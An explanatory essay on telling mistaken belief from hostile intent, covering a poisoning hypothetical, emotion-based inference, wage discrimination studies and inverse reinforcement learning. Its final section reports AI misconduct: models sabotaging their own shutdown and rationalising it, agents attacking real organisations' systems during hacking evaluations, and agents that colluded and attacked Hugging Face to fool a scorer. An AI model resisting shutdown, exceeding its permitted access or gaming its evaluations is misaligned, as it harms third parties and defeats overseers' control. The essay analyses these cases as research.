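The inequality implies that people should have responded to both the effort of checking and the likelihood of harm. Only the ratio c/p matters, so halving the agent's suspicion excuses her as much as doubling the effort of the check. An observer who makes allowances for effort but not for lack of suspicion will attribute indifference to people who had no reason to check. The result isn't strong enough to show that people make this mistake. Kovacevic and colleagues point out that their participants may have thought harm fairly likely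 even in the "improbable" stories, and that when serious harm is at stake people may expect an easy check however small the risk. The second possibility is consistent with the inequality, since a small p can still justify a check if w is large enough.

All this assumes that the question occurred to the agent. A negligent person may never have thought about the danger, in which case her failure to check isn't evidence that she weighed his safety and found it unimportant. Philosophers disagree about whether she deserves blame. *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses whether an agent must be aware that her conduct is wrong to be responsible for it, or only capable of that awareness. Sarin and Cushman, whose work Kirfel and colleagues review, suggest that punishing her could still be useful, because people who expect punishment for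 forgetting may come to remember automatically. They also found that people punish negligence less when the agent had taken reasonable precautions earlier. Such precautions are good evidence that she cared, and unlike a bad outcome taken as evidence of carelessness, they don't depend on how things turned out.

### What a reaction reveals

Surprise depends mainly on what someone expected, and displeasure on what she wanted. An observer can therefore use her expression when the outcome occurs to tell apart explanations that all fit the act.

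| What Grace believed and wanted | As he lifts the cup | When he collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Thought it was sugar, wishes him well | At ease | Surprised and distressed |
| Knew it was poison, wants him dead | Eager or tense | Pleased, not surprised |
| Knew it was poison, would rather he lived | Uneasy | Distressed, not surprised |
| Thought it was sugar, wants him dead | At ease | Surprised and pleased |

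We can't use the truth question and the no-harm question to tell the woman in the last row from an indifferent poisoner, but a look of delighted astonishment might distinguish them.

In *Rational inference of beliefs and desires from emotional expressions*, Wu, Baker and colleagues added expressions to inverse planning. In outline, their observer calculates

P(belief, desire | action, outcome, expression) ∝ P(expression | belief, desire, outcome) × P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

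If the person only watches the event, the term for the action drops out.

After Grace pours from the toxic jar, the probability of an honest mistake is 70% and the probability of "hostile and knew" is 27%. A witness then sees her look shocked and distressed. Suppose people react like that 80% of the time after an honest mistake, 20% if they knew but meant no harm, 5% if they were hostile and knew, and 10% if they were hostile and thought it was sugar. Her expression then raises the probability of an honest mistake to 97% and lowers the probability of "hostile and knew" to 2%.

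Wu, Baker and colleagues ran four experiments that varied whether a person wanted an outcome, expected it and caused it. Participants saw the person's emotional reactions and inferred her mental states. The researchers had decided what she wanted and expected, so participants' inferences could be marked right or wrong.

In two of the experiments, the person only watched the event. Participants could tell what she had wanted, but had more trouble inferring her beliefs if they saw only her reaction to the actual outcome. An unhappy face shows that she didn't want the outcome, but she may have expected it all along. If she looked happy just beforehand, the change shows that she had expected a different result. In Grace's case, a witness who saw her face as she handed over the cup could be as useful as one who saw it when he collapsed.

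In the other two experiments, the agent caused the event herself, and participants also considered how likely her action was. When the action was improbable given what she believed and wanted, they failed to infer her beliefs even after seeing both reactions. The model's correlation with people's judgements was at least 0.95 throughout, so it predicted their failures as well as their successes.

Sound reasoning can produce those failures. Suppose Grace looks miserable both as she hands over the cup and as the drinker collapses. Suppose also that this is ten times as likely if she knew about the poison and wished him no harm as under any other explanation. That explanation started at 2.7%, because harmless people who know about poison hardly ever serve it. Her misery raises it only to 21%, and an honest mistake is still the most probable explanation at 56%. If Grace knew and was acting under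 a threat, a careful observer would probably misjudge her. Learning about the threat would help the observer more than further evidence about her face, because the threat would explain why she poured.

### Judging without a face

An observer who can't see the agent's reaction has to rely more on his prior. Proft, Waddington and Köymen (2025), in *Young children give transgressors the benefit of the doubt*, showed five-year-olds picture stories in which someone breaks or spoils another person's property. In one, Anna is carrying her grandmother's cups, and in the last picture they lie broken on the floor. Depending on the version, Anna looks pleased or shocked, or her face is blank.

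In the first study, 54 pairs of children chose between a picture of Anna tripping over a rug and one of her tilting the tray. They mostly chose the deliberate act when she looked pleased and the accident when she looked shocked. When her face was missing, they chose the two pictures about equally often.

Proft and colleagues suspected that the picture of the deliberate act, and perhaps a practice story in which a girl pulls her sister's hair, had suggested malice to the children. In the second study they removed both, and 36 new pairs had to think of a cause themselves. Of the 18 pairs who saw a blank face, 17 said the damage was accidental in all three stories. Those who saw a pleased face were split between accident and intention. A third study found the same pattern in 36 children whom an experimenter interviewed alone.

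A strong prior for accidents would explain both results. If a child starts 90% sure that damage like this is accidental, and a pleased face is nine times as likely after a deliberate act, she ends up 50% sure. The children's even split fits that, although it could also mean that half of them were sure of one answer and half of the other. The change between the first two studies shows how easily a question can shift the prior. A lawyer may affect a jury in a similar way by first describing how a poisoner would have done it.

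The accidents here were slips, like tripping over a rug, and the children didn't have to infer a false belief. Proft and colleagues also didn't ask about blame or punishment, so a child who called the damage an accident might still have wanted Anna to get into trouble. And broken cups are a mild harm with an obvious innocent cause. Children gave more accidental explanations for the cups than for a broken necklace, which suggests that they considered how easily each could be broken by accident.

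### Pretended ignorance

The children had no reason to think that Anna was faking her expression, but Grace has good reason to look shocked, especially if she meant to kill. In the calculation, shock and distress lowered the probability of "hostile and knew" from 27% to 2%, because only 5% of people in that position were assumed to look that way. If 60% of poisoners fake it, the probability falls only to 22%. The same expression loses most of its value as evidence when guilty people are nearly as likely to show it as innocent ones.

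People seem to be good at this kind of pretence, at least in games. Mazor, Firestone and Phillips (2026), in *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, tested 1,001 adults on Battleship, where a player searches a grid for hidden ships, or Hangman, where a player guesses a hidden word letter by letter. They showed players the solution and asked them to play as though they hadn't seen it. Pretenders needed about as many guesses as genuine players and reproduced the effect of uncertainty on decision times, and other people couldn't tell that they were pretending.

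This is a reason to doubt our ability to spot feigned ignorance, though pretending in a game differs from pretending after a death. The players were told to pretend, had nothing serious to lose, and had to imitate a series of guesses. A poisoner has to control her face, voice and answers while under suspicion.

An observer can allow for pretence by asking how much a guilty person would lose by giving a sign of innocence. If Grace is guilty, she will fake any sign that loses her less than she gains from being believed. A poisoner loses almost nothing by looking shocked, but much more by telling the ambulance crew at once which jar the powder came from, since that may save the man she wanted dead. If Grace had put the same powder in her own cup and drunk from it, almost no one would think she knew it was poisonous. The guilty must also have more to lose from giving the sign than the innocent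 do. Weeping for an hour at the funeral is tiring for anybody, so the effort alone doesn't help an observer tell them apart.

Timing matters because people fake signs only for an audience. If a camera that Grace didn't know about recorded her shock while she was alone with the body, the 5% figure is closer to the truth than the 60%. The same is true if she messaged a friend that morning to complain that her colleague takes too much sugar. But a careful poisoner may expect an investigation and prepare for it, perhaps by asking loudly in front of others whether anyone has seen the sugar. Early evidence is valuable when the agent had no reason to think anyone would examine it, which an early date doesn't guarantee.

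Wilful ignorance is harder to expose than feigned ignorance because it is at least partly real. If Grace stopped the storeman before he could tell her about the jar, she can truthfully say that nobody told her, and her shock may be genuine. The evidence against her is the conversation she cut short, so an observer who looks only at how she behaved afterwards will miss it.

A direct test of what someone knows also has to come before the harm. If a guest had offered Grace a sip of the coffee before her colleague drank it, an innocent Grace would probably have accepted and a guilty one would have made an excuse. After he collapses, Grace would refuse either way, because even if she were innocent, she would by then have learned that the coffee was poisoned.

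## Unequal wage offers: prejudice or mistaken belief

Grace poured the coffee once, so an observer has little behaviour to work with. An employer who makes hundreds of wage offers leaves a much longer record, and economists have spent decades trying to work out from such records why some groups get lower offers than others. But even with a complete record of offers, an observer can't separate the employer's beliefs from her desires.

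Suppose an employer offers workers from group B 2 less than equally qualified workers from group A. Suppose also that each offer follows this rule:

offer = believed productivity − penalty for dislike

She may think that B workers produce 2 less and have nothing against them. She may think the groups are equally productive but dislike B workers enough to take 2 off their offer. Or she may think that B workers produce 3 less but like them enough to add 1. Any belief and penalty that add up to 2 give the same offers, just as several combinations of hope and hunger could send the student around the building to look for a food truck.

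Suppose someone shows her accurate records in which the groups are equally productive, and the gap falls to 0.5. If she believes the records, she no longer expects any difference, so the remaining 0.5 comes from dislike and the other 1.5 came from a false belief. But she may only partly believe them. If her beliefs move a fraction k of the way to the truth, a fall of 1.5 means she originally underestimated B workers by 1.5/k, and the penalty for dislike is 2 − 1.5/k.

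| How far her beliefs moved | False belief at the start | Penalty for dislike |
|---|---|---|
| All the way | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Three-quarters of the way | 2 | 0 |
| Half of the way | 3 | −1 (she favours group B) |

An observer who takes her trust in the records for granted could therefore find prejudice in an employer who was only mistaken and sceptical.

Economists call discrimination "taste-based" when it comes from dislike and "statistical" when it comes from beliefs about a group's productivity. The penalty in the formula covers two kinds of dislike. An employer who wants B workers to be poorer has a hostile goal. An employer who finds them unpleasant to deal with, and pays them less to make up for it, knows that they lose money but isn't aiming at their loss, so the harm is a side effect.

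### Different employers who make the same decisions

Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, argue that researchers who overlook false beliefs will mistake them for prejudice. In their model, an employer sees a worker's test score, combines it with what she believes about the worker's group, and hires him if the productivity she expects is high enough. The lowest score she accepts is

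score needed = u + (τ/η) × (u − μ)

Here u is the expected productivity she requires, which may be higher for a group she dislikes, and μ is what she believes the group's average to be. The ratio τ/η is large if she thinks the group's members are very similar or the test is unreliable. In both cases she relies more on the group's average and less on the score.

In one of their numerical examples, the employer believes that group M averages 5 and requires an expected productivity of 6. With τ at 0.5 and η at 2, she requires a score of 6.25 from an M worker and 6.75 from an F worker. All three employers in the table would set these same requirements. The last column applies the same formula to five results from the same kind of test, which make η five times as large.

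| Average she believes F has | Expected productivity she requires of F | Source of the gap | Gap with one test | Gap with five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.0 | Belief | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 4.5 | 6.3 | Belief and dislike | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 6.4 | Dislike | 0.50 | 0.42 |

Bohren and colleagues call the set of all such combinations an isodiscrimination curve. An employer's beliefs about the test can also place her on this curve. Someone who likes both groups equally and thinks them equally productive will still require 6.75 from F workers if she thinks the test is only a third as precise for them.

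Researchers often try to find the source of the gap by measuring how productive the workers really are. Suppose they find that F workers average 4.5. If they assume that the employer knows this, they choose the middle row and conclude that she dislikes F workers a little. But if she believes the average is 3, she has no dislike, and if she believes it is 5, she dislikes them more than the researchers think. The measurement rules out an employer with accurate beliefs and no dislike, since she would have required a score of only about 6.38, but the researchers still can't tell whether this employer has mistaken beliefs, dislikes F workers, or both.

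An observer who assumes that Grace knew the truth about the powder makes the same error. In her case, the error mostly makes an accident look like murder. With an employer, it can also hide a prejudice when a false belief that flatters the worker partly offsets the prejudice's effect on the wage offer.

To find out how common the assumption was, Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 papers that tested for discrimination, published in ten economics journals between 1990 and 2018. Of these, 102 found discrimination. Sixty-five discussed whether it came from preferences or beliefs, and 49 tested this, but only 11 mentioned that the beliefs might be wrong and seven tested for it. Bohren and colleagues consider false beliefs a reasonable alternative explanation in nearly all of the others. Those papers may still have reached the right conclusion, but their evidence rarely ruled out false beliefs.

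Experience may not correct an employer's beliefs about F workers. If she seldom hires them, she seldom learns how well they would have done, and she may interpret what she does learn through a mistaken idea of how the groups differ. Persistent underpayment is therefore not strong evidence that she knows they are worth more.

### Employers who guessed the scores

Bohren and colleagues tested their argument with a small labour market. They recruited 589 people online, two-thirds from the United States and the rest from India, to answer 50 maths questions. Another 577 people acted as employers. Each employer saw the profiles of 20 workers and named the highest wage she would pay each one. The profiles gave the workers' age, gender and country, along with details such as a favourite film, but not their scores.

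The researchers then picked one of the workers and drew a random number. If the employer's offer to him was higher than that number, she paid him that many cents and received one cent for every question he had answered correctly. An employer who cared only about her average earnings did best by offering the score she expected, so the researchers could compare offers directly with scores.

After making their offers, the employers estimated each group's average score.

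| Comparison | Gap in offers | Gap in actual scores | Gap in scores employers expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indians over Americans | 2.14 | −0.65 | 2.72 |
| Men over women | 1.05 | 3.32 | 1.89 |
| 33 and under over older workers | 0.54 | 0.37 | 1.84 |

Employers offered Indians more than Americans, although the Americans had scored slightly higher (a difference that could be due to chance). A researcher who assumed that employers knew the scores would infer a prejudice of 2.79 points against Americans. But employers expected Indians to score 2.72 points higher, which more than explains the offers and leaves an apparent prejudice of 0.58 points against Indians. For men and women, accounting for employers' beliefs reduces the apparent prejudice against men from 2.27 points to 0.84.

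Even these remainders may not reflect dislike. In all three rows, employers' offers differed less between groups than their expectations did. Bohren and colleagues mention that employers may have been cautious about risk, and that people may want to treat groups equally out of fairness. Either could produce this pattern in an employer who did not dislike Indians, men or the young.

Employers stated their beliefs after making their offers, so they might have reported beliefs that justified those offers. To test this, the researchers gave half of them large rewards for accurate estimates, and their answers were nearly identical to the other half's. A bigger limitation is that an employer's estimate for a group correlated only weakly (between 0.10 and 0.15) with what she offered its members. The stated beliefs therefore explain the average gap much better than they explain any one employer's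 offers, and an observer who has to judge one person, as in Grace's case, can't rely on the average.

Finally, the employers saw the groups' true average scores and made offers to ten more workers. The advantage for Indians halved, from 2.14 to 1.07. When the researchers controlled for workers' other characteristics and compared each employer's later offers with her earlier ones, the advantage fell from 2.02 to 0.37. They conclude that most of the original discrimination came from false beliefs.

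Correcting a false belief can make treatment less equal. The advantage for men grew from 1.05 to about 1.7 after the correction, because employers had underestimated how much higher the men had scored.

The estimates and the correction lead to conflicting conclusions about dislike. If the employers fully accepted that the Americans had scored higher, an advantage of 1.07 for Indians can only mean that they preferred Indians, but their earlier estimates suggested a slight preference for Americans. Most likely, they didn't fully accept the figures. If offers follow beliefs point for point, a fall of 1.07 means that employers moved about a third of the way from what they had expected to the truth, and the larger fall in the other analysis means they moved about half of the way. This can't be checked because Bohren and colleagues didn't ask about beliefs a second time.

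Bohren and colleagues also suggest using the correction to distinguish people who believe bad things about a group because they dislike it from people who simply lack good information. They expect the information to change the second group's offers but not the first's. This use takes more care, because an employer who distrusts the figures could also leave her offers unchanged.

### Finding mistakes without asking about beliefs

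Researchers can question the employers in an experiment, but they can rarely find out what a judge believed when she detained someone years ago. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, gives conditions under which researchers can detect systematic mistakes in real hiring, medical diagnosis and pretrial release decisions, and derives a statistical test for these mistakes. In an earlier version, Rambachan explains that they are hard to detect because researchers know neither what the decision makers prefer nor what information they have.

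Decisions can still reveal a mistake, as a made-up case shows. A judge releases defendants before trial if she thinks their risk of missing court is below some limit, but nobody knows that limit. Of the younger defendants she releases, 30% miss court. Of the older defendants she detains, only 10% would have missed court. Suppose her limit is the same for both groups. If she judged risk correctly, everyone she releases would be below the limit and everyone she detains would be above it. The limit would then have to be at least 30% and at most 10%, which is impossible, so she must have misjudged the risk in at least one group.

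This works whether she is harsh or lenient, and even if she had information about the defendants that the researchers lack, provided she interpreted it correctly. But it depends on her applying the same risk limit to both groups. If she tolerates a 35% risk from the young and only 5% from everyone else, she may have made no mistake. The researchers also have to estimate what the detained defendants would have done, perhaps from similar people whom other judges released.

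The researchers avoid asking about her beliefs by assuming something about her desires. The same reasoning could apply to a safety inspector who approves dangerous machines and rejects safe ones, if we assume that he cares equally about the people who use them.

### Why more behaviour doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a record of behavior, however long and varied, cannot leave only one explanation unless the observer also makes assumptions about how the person turns desires into actions.

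They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she values, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her biases and limitations, including those that lead to false beliefs. Her policy is what she would do in every situation. They assume the observer already knows this policy perfectly, so he can learn nothing more by watching her.

Their theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is very short: choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. Complete knowledge of someone's behaviour therefore rules out no desire whatsoever. For example, all of these fit everything Grace has ever done or would do:

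- She values exactly the things she does, and always does what she values.
- She values the opposite, and always does whatever she values least.
- She values nothing, and acts as she does for no reason.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that an observer can't rule out these absurd explanations by preferring simpler ones. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation that fits must reproduce the policy when the observer applies the planner to the reward function, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the policy itself. The absurd explanations are hardly longer than that, because each adds only a few words to the policy, such as "whatever she does is what she values". Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account of human desires and biases is longer, so an observer who prefers short programs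 will favour the absurd explanations.

An observer might set those three aside by hand, but a harder case is the realistic account with every desire reversed and the planner reversed too, so that it works against the desires it is given. This account produces the same behaviour, and its program is longer by about two minus signs. Simplicity therefore gives no useful reason to think that Grace wanted her colleague alive rather than dead.

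The argument about simplicity is less rigorous than the theorem. A program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann claim only that their conclusion holds for reasonable languages, which have no settled definition. When most of us call an explanation of behaviour simple, we probably also mean that it treats people as roughly trying to get what they want, which is a sensible assumption about people rather than a measure of program length.

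Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative and point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that people share many of these assumptions. The theorem means that behaviour alone can't confirm such judgments of irrationality, though it doesn't show that they are wrong. It also applies to speech, since answering a question is an action. When an employer says that she expects Indians to score higher, we can infer her belief from her words only because we assume that people usually report their beliefs honestly.

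In practice, everyone who infers desires from behaviour assumes some planner, such as softmax choice. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study two problems with this. Several reward functions may fit the behaviour even if the assumed planner is right, and the planner is never exactly right, because no model captures everything about how people choose. An observer therefore needs to know whether a small error in the planner causes a small or large error in the inferred desires. Skalse and Abate derive conditions that determine which departures from the standard models an observer can tolerate. They also cite experiments by Chan and co-workers (2021) in which the wrong planner led to large errors about rewards, but the errors shrank as the planner became more realistic. If this holds generally, an observer needs only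 a fairly good account of human error.

### Assuming how people go wrong

In their 2016 work on ignorant and inconsistent agents, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman specify in advance how an agent may depart from the best action. Besides holding false beliefs, an agent may discount the future hyperbolically, which means a reward loses value quickly over the first short delay and more slowly after that. Their program jointly infers which of these errors the agent makes and what she likes.

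If a reward after a delay of d minutes is worth its full value divided by 1 + d, a person's choice can change as she gets closer to one of the rewards. Suppose she values a healthy dinner at 15 and a doughnut at 10. The doughnut shop is five minutes away, and the café that serves the dinner is two minutes beyond it. At home, the dinner is worth 15/8, or about 1.9, and the doughnut 10/6, or about 1.7, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the shop, the doughnut is worth 10 and the dinner only 5, so she goes in.

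If this happens every evening, an observer who allows only for random slips will conclude that she prefers doughnuts. One who allows for hyperbolic discounting has another explanation, and he can test it on days when her route doesn't pass the shop. If she reaches the café on those days, a simple preference for doughnuts no longer explains her behavior.

This avoids the impossibility result because the observer rules out most planners before he starts, including anyone who always works against her own goals. But if he has also left out the error that a person actually makes, he will have to explain it by her desires, and a false belief can look like malice again.

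Marklund and Van Roy separate goals from beliefs in a different kind of data, a person's preferences between short stretches of behaviour. As with the robot and the treasure, the score of each stretch is the reward along the way plus V, the person's estimate of the reward that will follow. Two stretches that end in the same place have the same V, so a preference between them depends only on the reward along the way. Once the observer has worked out the rewards, he can use stretches that end in different places to find out what she expects next. Someone who cares only about winning at chess may prefer a sequence of moves in which she captures the queen. An observer who left out V could conclude that she likes capturing queens for its own sake.

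Similarly, if an employer chooses between two workers whose output she has already measured and found equal, her beliefs about their groups should give her no reason to favor either one, so a consistent preference for one group would suggest dislike of the other.

Their approach can still recover suitable rewards when its assumption about how people compare stretches is wrong. It does so if people ignore the future entirely, or if they judge each action against the best one available and both the person and the learner have correct and consistent beliefs. Methods that assume people compare stretches in either of those ways generally fail if people actually add an estimate of what comes next.

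But their theorem requires the person to judge every stretch by one consistent picture of the future, in which the effects of where a stretch ends eventually wear off. This second condition is more plausible for a robot crossing a grid than for a harm that nobody can undo.

### What separates a belief from a desire

Observers have four main ways to tell prejudice from mistaken belief, and each needs an assumption that doesn't come from the behaviour itself. In the 2025 published version of their paper, Bohren and colleagues recommend the last three in the table for studies of discrimination. Models like the food-truck one use the first.

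| Evidence | How it separates belief from desire | What the observer must assume |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent saw | He works out what she believed, then finds the desire that explains the act | She noticed it, updated sensibly, and began with beliefs he can estimate |
| Choices with more or less information | Differences due to her prior beliefs shrink as information grows | Her desires stay the same, and each new piece of information is of the same kind |
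| What she says she believes | He compares her choices with her stated beliefs | She is honest, and these are the beliefs she acted on |
| A correction of her belief | The change in her behaviour shows how much the belief mattered | The correction is accurate, she accepts it, and it changes nothing else |

The condition that new information be of the same kind excludes some natural experiments. Five results from one test meet it, but a test result plus a school record does not, because the employer may think that school records are more informative about one group and tests about another. More evidence of the same kind also doesn't show which belief was responsible, because an employer who underestimates F workers and one who distrusts their test results can respond to extra tests in exactly the same way.

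Correcting a mistaken belief requires accurate records, which can be hard to find outside an experiment. Bohren and colleagues cite evidence that police officers are more likely to understate the speeds of white drivers than those of minority drivers, so a comparison based on those records would use biased figures. They also describe minority baseball pitchers who expect unfair decisions from umpires and change how they pitch, which makes their results look worse. An employer who trusted records like these would replace one false belief with another. A correction can also affect more than the belief, because telling employers that one group scores slightly lower may draw their attention to a difference they had been ignoring.

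Some researchers try to isolate dislike by comparing evaluators from different groups, assuming that the groups have the same beliefs and differ only in dislike. In the experiment with maths scores, male and female employers did expect the same gap between men and women, but American and Indian employers expected different gaps between the two countries, so this method would have failed for nationality.

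Any of these assumptions can fail, so an observer learns most by combining methods that depend on different ones. The employers' estimates and their response to the true scores led to different conclusions about dislike, which showed that at least one assumption was false. A researcher using only one of the methods would have had no sign of the problem.

Most of these methods cannot be used after a death. Nobody can tell Grace what the powder is and watch whether she still pours it, and her own account of what she believed is the least trustworthy evidence in the case. Investigators may still be able to work out what she saw from the position of the jar and the wording of its label. Her earlier choices may also help. If she had handled the same powder on other days from a jar that she knew was marked "poison", and had carefully kept it away from everyone's cups, then investigators have evidence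 of how she acts when she knows the powder is poisonous.

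## AI agents that did damage: confusion or a hostile goal

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions such as running commands or sending emails. Investigators can test an agent in a way they can't test Grace, by putting the same model through the same events a thousand times and changing one sentence of its instructions. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. This text, called a chain of thought, may record how the model interpreted its situation when it did the damage.

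We can ask what such an agent believed or wanted without assuming that it feels anything, just as we could for the student in the food-truck model.

### Models that interfered with their own shutdown

In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) of Palisade Research gave AI models simple maths problems and told them partway through that their computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs. Three OpenAI models sometimes did so even when their instructions included the words "allow yourself to be shut down".

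A model might do this because it doesn't know that the user cares more about the shutdown than about the maths. It would then be like the elephants that never saw which toy the lion preferred. Or it might know what the user wants but put the maths first anyway, or it might want to keep running for its own sake.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind tested the first explanation by telling the model more about the user's priorities. They built their own version of the task and ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition.

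| Condition | Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| Instructions mention only the maths | 7% |
| Instructions add that a shutdown notice may come and the model must comply | 84% |
| Instructions add that shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| As above, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the maths | 100% |

The 7% overstates how bad the original behaviour was, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted any response other than immediate compliance as a failure, including looking around or trying to save the answers. When given the clearest instructions, o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each.

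These models look mistaken about what the user wanted, judging by whether they would still have acted if they had known the truth. The last row is also evidence against a strong wish to keep running, since a model with that wish should still have acted on it after the maths was finished.

A weak wish could still be present, because zero failures in 1,000 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. Under softmax choice with β at 1, that rate means resisting had a utility at least 5.8 units lower than complying. The threat of replacement could have made resisting 1 or 2 units more attractive without any visible effect. Testing the threat in the condition with 84% compliance would have been more informative, because making resisting one unit more attractive there would have cut compliance to about 66%.

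Schlatter and colleagues had tried something similar, warning models that the computer held their only copy and that they would "never run again". Every model they tested resisted more after this warning. But the researchers thought the models probably recognised such a dramatic warning as fiction, so it may have changed the models' beliefs about the situation as well as what they stood to lose.

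Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, with less success. One OpenAI model, codex-mini, still prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs when told to allow it even with the task unfinished. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their own version and confirmed that it worked less well than theirs, but they did not report results for codex-mini. A reader of Palisade's post did test codex-mini, using instructions that awarded points for allowing the shutdown, and it resisted once in 100 runs. Those instructions changed the model's incentives as well as its information, so the result doesn't show that the model had been confused.

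Replying to the Google DeepMind analysis, a Palisade team member agreed that a drive to complete tasks explains much of the behaviour, and said Palisade had never attributed it to a general wish to survive. The team member added that the clearest instructions did not eliminate resistance in every model, and that a long enough search can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour. This is a fair warning about reruns, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda wrote their wording for Gemini, and it worked unchanged on two OpenAI models.

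Even if the models were trying to finish the maths, they may not have been mistaken about what the user wanted. A model that knows its user wants the shutdown, and prevents it to finish the maths, wants the interference as a means to an end, even if it has no wish to survive. One critic of the analysis argued that this is the real danger, because almost any goal is harder to achieve after a shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's results show that clear instructions outweighed this reason to prevent a shutdown in the models they tested, at least in this task.

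### Checking the reasons a model gives

The models' own explanations could not establish whether the sabotage came from confusion or a hostile goal. Schlatter and colleagues couldn't see the OpenAI models' chains of thought, so they asked the models afterwards what they had done. Many admitted the sabotage and wrote that they had needed to finish the task. Some claimed that their instructions had told them to override the shutdown, when the instructions said the opposite.

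Models often reported that they had ignored the shutdown instruction because it came from the user, and the developer's instructions took priority. The researchers tested this explanation by moving the shutdown instruction into the developer's instructions. If the explanation had been right, the models should have complied more. Instead, they sabotaged the shutdown more often, which suggests that the explanation was a rationalisation.

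Rajamanoharan and Nanda read the reasoning Gemini produced as it acted, and often found speculation that the shutdown notice was part of a puzzle and that the real challenge was to get around it. Such speculation appeared in 33% of the non-compliant runs under the original instructions and in 89% of those under the first warning, which were fewer. They compare the situation to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. A player might reasonably assume that the announcement is part of the game.

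This makes confusion more plausible, but the figures don't include how often Gemini had the same suspicion in runs where it complied. If the suspicion was just as common in those runs, it doesn't explain the difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro also classified the reasoning, although people checked a sample of the results. A critic replied that the warning was clear enough, since someone taking a maths quiz who has been told to let a person take their pen doesn't usually hide it.

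### Real organisations taken for part of an exercise

In three incidents, AI agents learned more about their situation while they were still acting. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described the incidents on 30 July 2026 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. The models were doing exercises that required them to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

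Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model got into a real organisation's systems. Four of them affected the same organisation.

| Model | What it first took the target to be | What it later concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | The exercise's fictional company, which shared its name with a real one | The system was real | Continued in all four |
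| Claude Mythos 5, one run | A simulated public software registry | It might be on the real internet, then that it was in a simulation after all | Continued |
| An internal research model, one run | Simulated machines in the exercise | The machine it had entered was real | Stopped |

The research model behaved most like an agent that had made a mistake. It noticed that the machine belonged to an account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that it was real, and stopped without anyone telling it to. By then it had scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broken into one company's application.

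Opus 4.7 is harder to classify. In two of its four runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It had corrected its belief about whether the target was real but still thought it had permission to attack. It is as if Grace realised that the powder was poison and decided that the factory must have meant her to serve it. Later in its analysis, Anthropic claims that the runs that continued did so because the model assumed the real system was part of the challenge, but its detailed account reports that reasoning in only two of the four runs and gives no reason for the other two.

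Even in those two runs, the reasoning could be an excuse. Suppose a model that sincerely believes it has permission writes such a sentence 80% of the time, and a model that only wants the flag writes one 40% of the time to justify carrying on. An observer who starts out 50% sure that the belief is sincere should be 67% sure after reading the sentence.

Before it did the damage, Mythos 5 reasoned that if this was the real internet, what it was about to do would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, because it didn't recognise the authorities vouching for the security of its connections and because the computers gave the year as 2026. The authorities were genuine and the year was correct. A real computer in 2026 would also show that year, so the date was no good reason to think the internet was simulated. The model never reconsidered, and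 when real systems began running the code it had released, it took them for scripted parts of the exercise. Fifteen systems ran the code, including one belonging to a security company that the model had not known existed.

Mythos 5's statement that a real attack would be wrong is useful evidence, because it implies that the model would stop if it knew the attack was real. But Opus 4.7 learned that its target was real and didn't stop, so a model's disapproval of real attacks doesn't reliably predict what it will do. Mythos 5 also carried on despite some risk that it was wrong. As with Grace and the unread label, we can't tell from this how little it valued the possible victims unless we know how strong its doubts were, and nobody has quantified them. Anthropic considers the lengths Mythos 5 went to less than ideal, whatever it believed.

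Anthropic concludes that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, and found no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. The misleading instructions support this conclusion, but the company was judging its own models, mostly from their written reasoning. It acknowledges that three incidents are not a controlled comparison, and was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents. It reports no reruns, but a useful one would place each model in a properly sealed network and separately vary when the model sees signs that a target is real and whether its instructions permit attacks on real systems.

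### An attack to find out how the scoring worked

METR investigated agents that knew much more about what they were doing. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, when about 1,200 of them began communicating without permission. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that their main motive seems to have been to understand how the automated scorer worked.

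Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. They found another way to produce the right answers, but believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. They hoped to find information at Hugging Face that would help them fool the scorer. OpenAI had not set up such a check, and according to METR the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

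A false belief contributed to the attack but did not excuse it. Grace was wrong about whether the powder would hurt anyone, whereas these agents were wrong about whether the attack would help them. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. An observer who knew only that the agents were mistaken, and that the truth would probably have removed their reason to attack, could wrongly group them with the research model that stopped.

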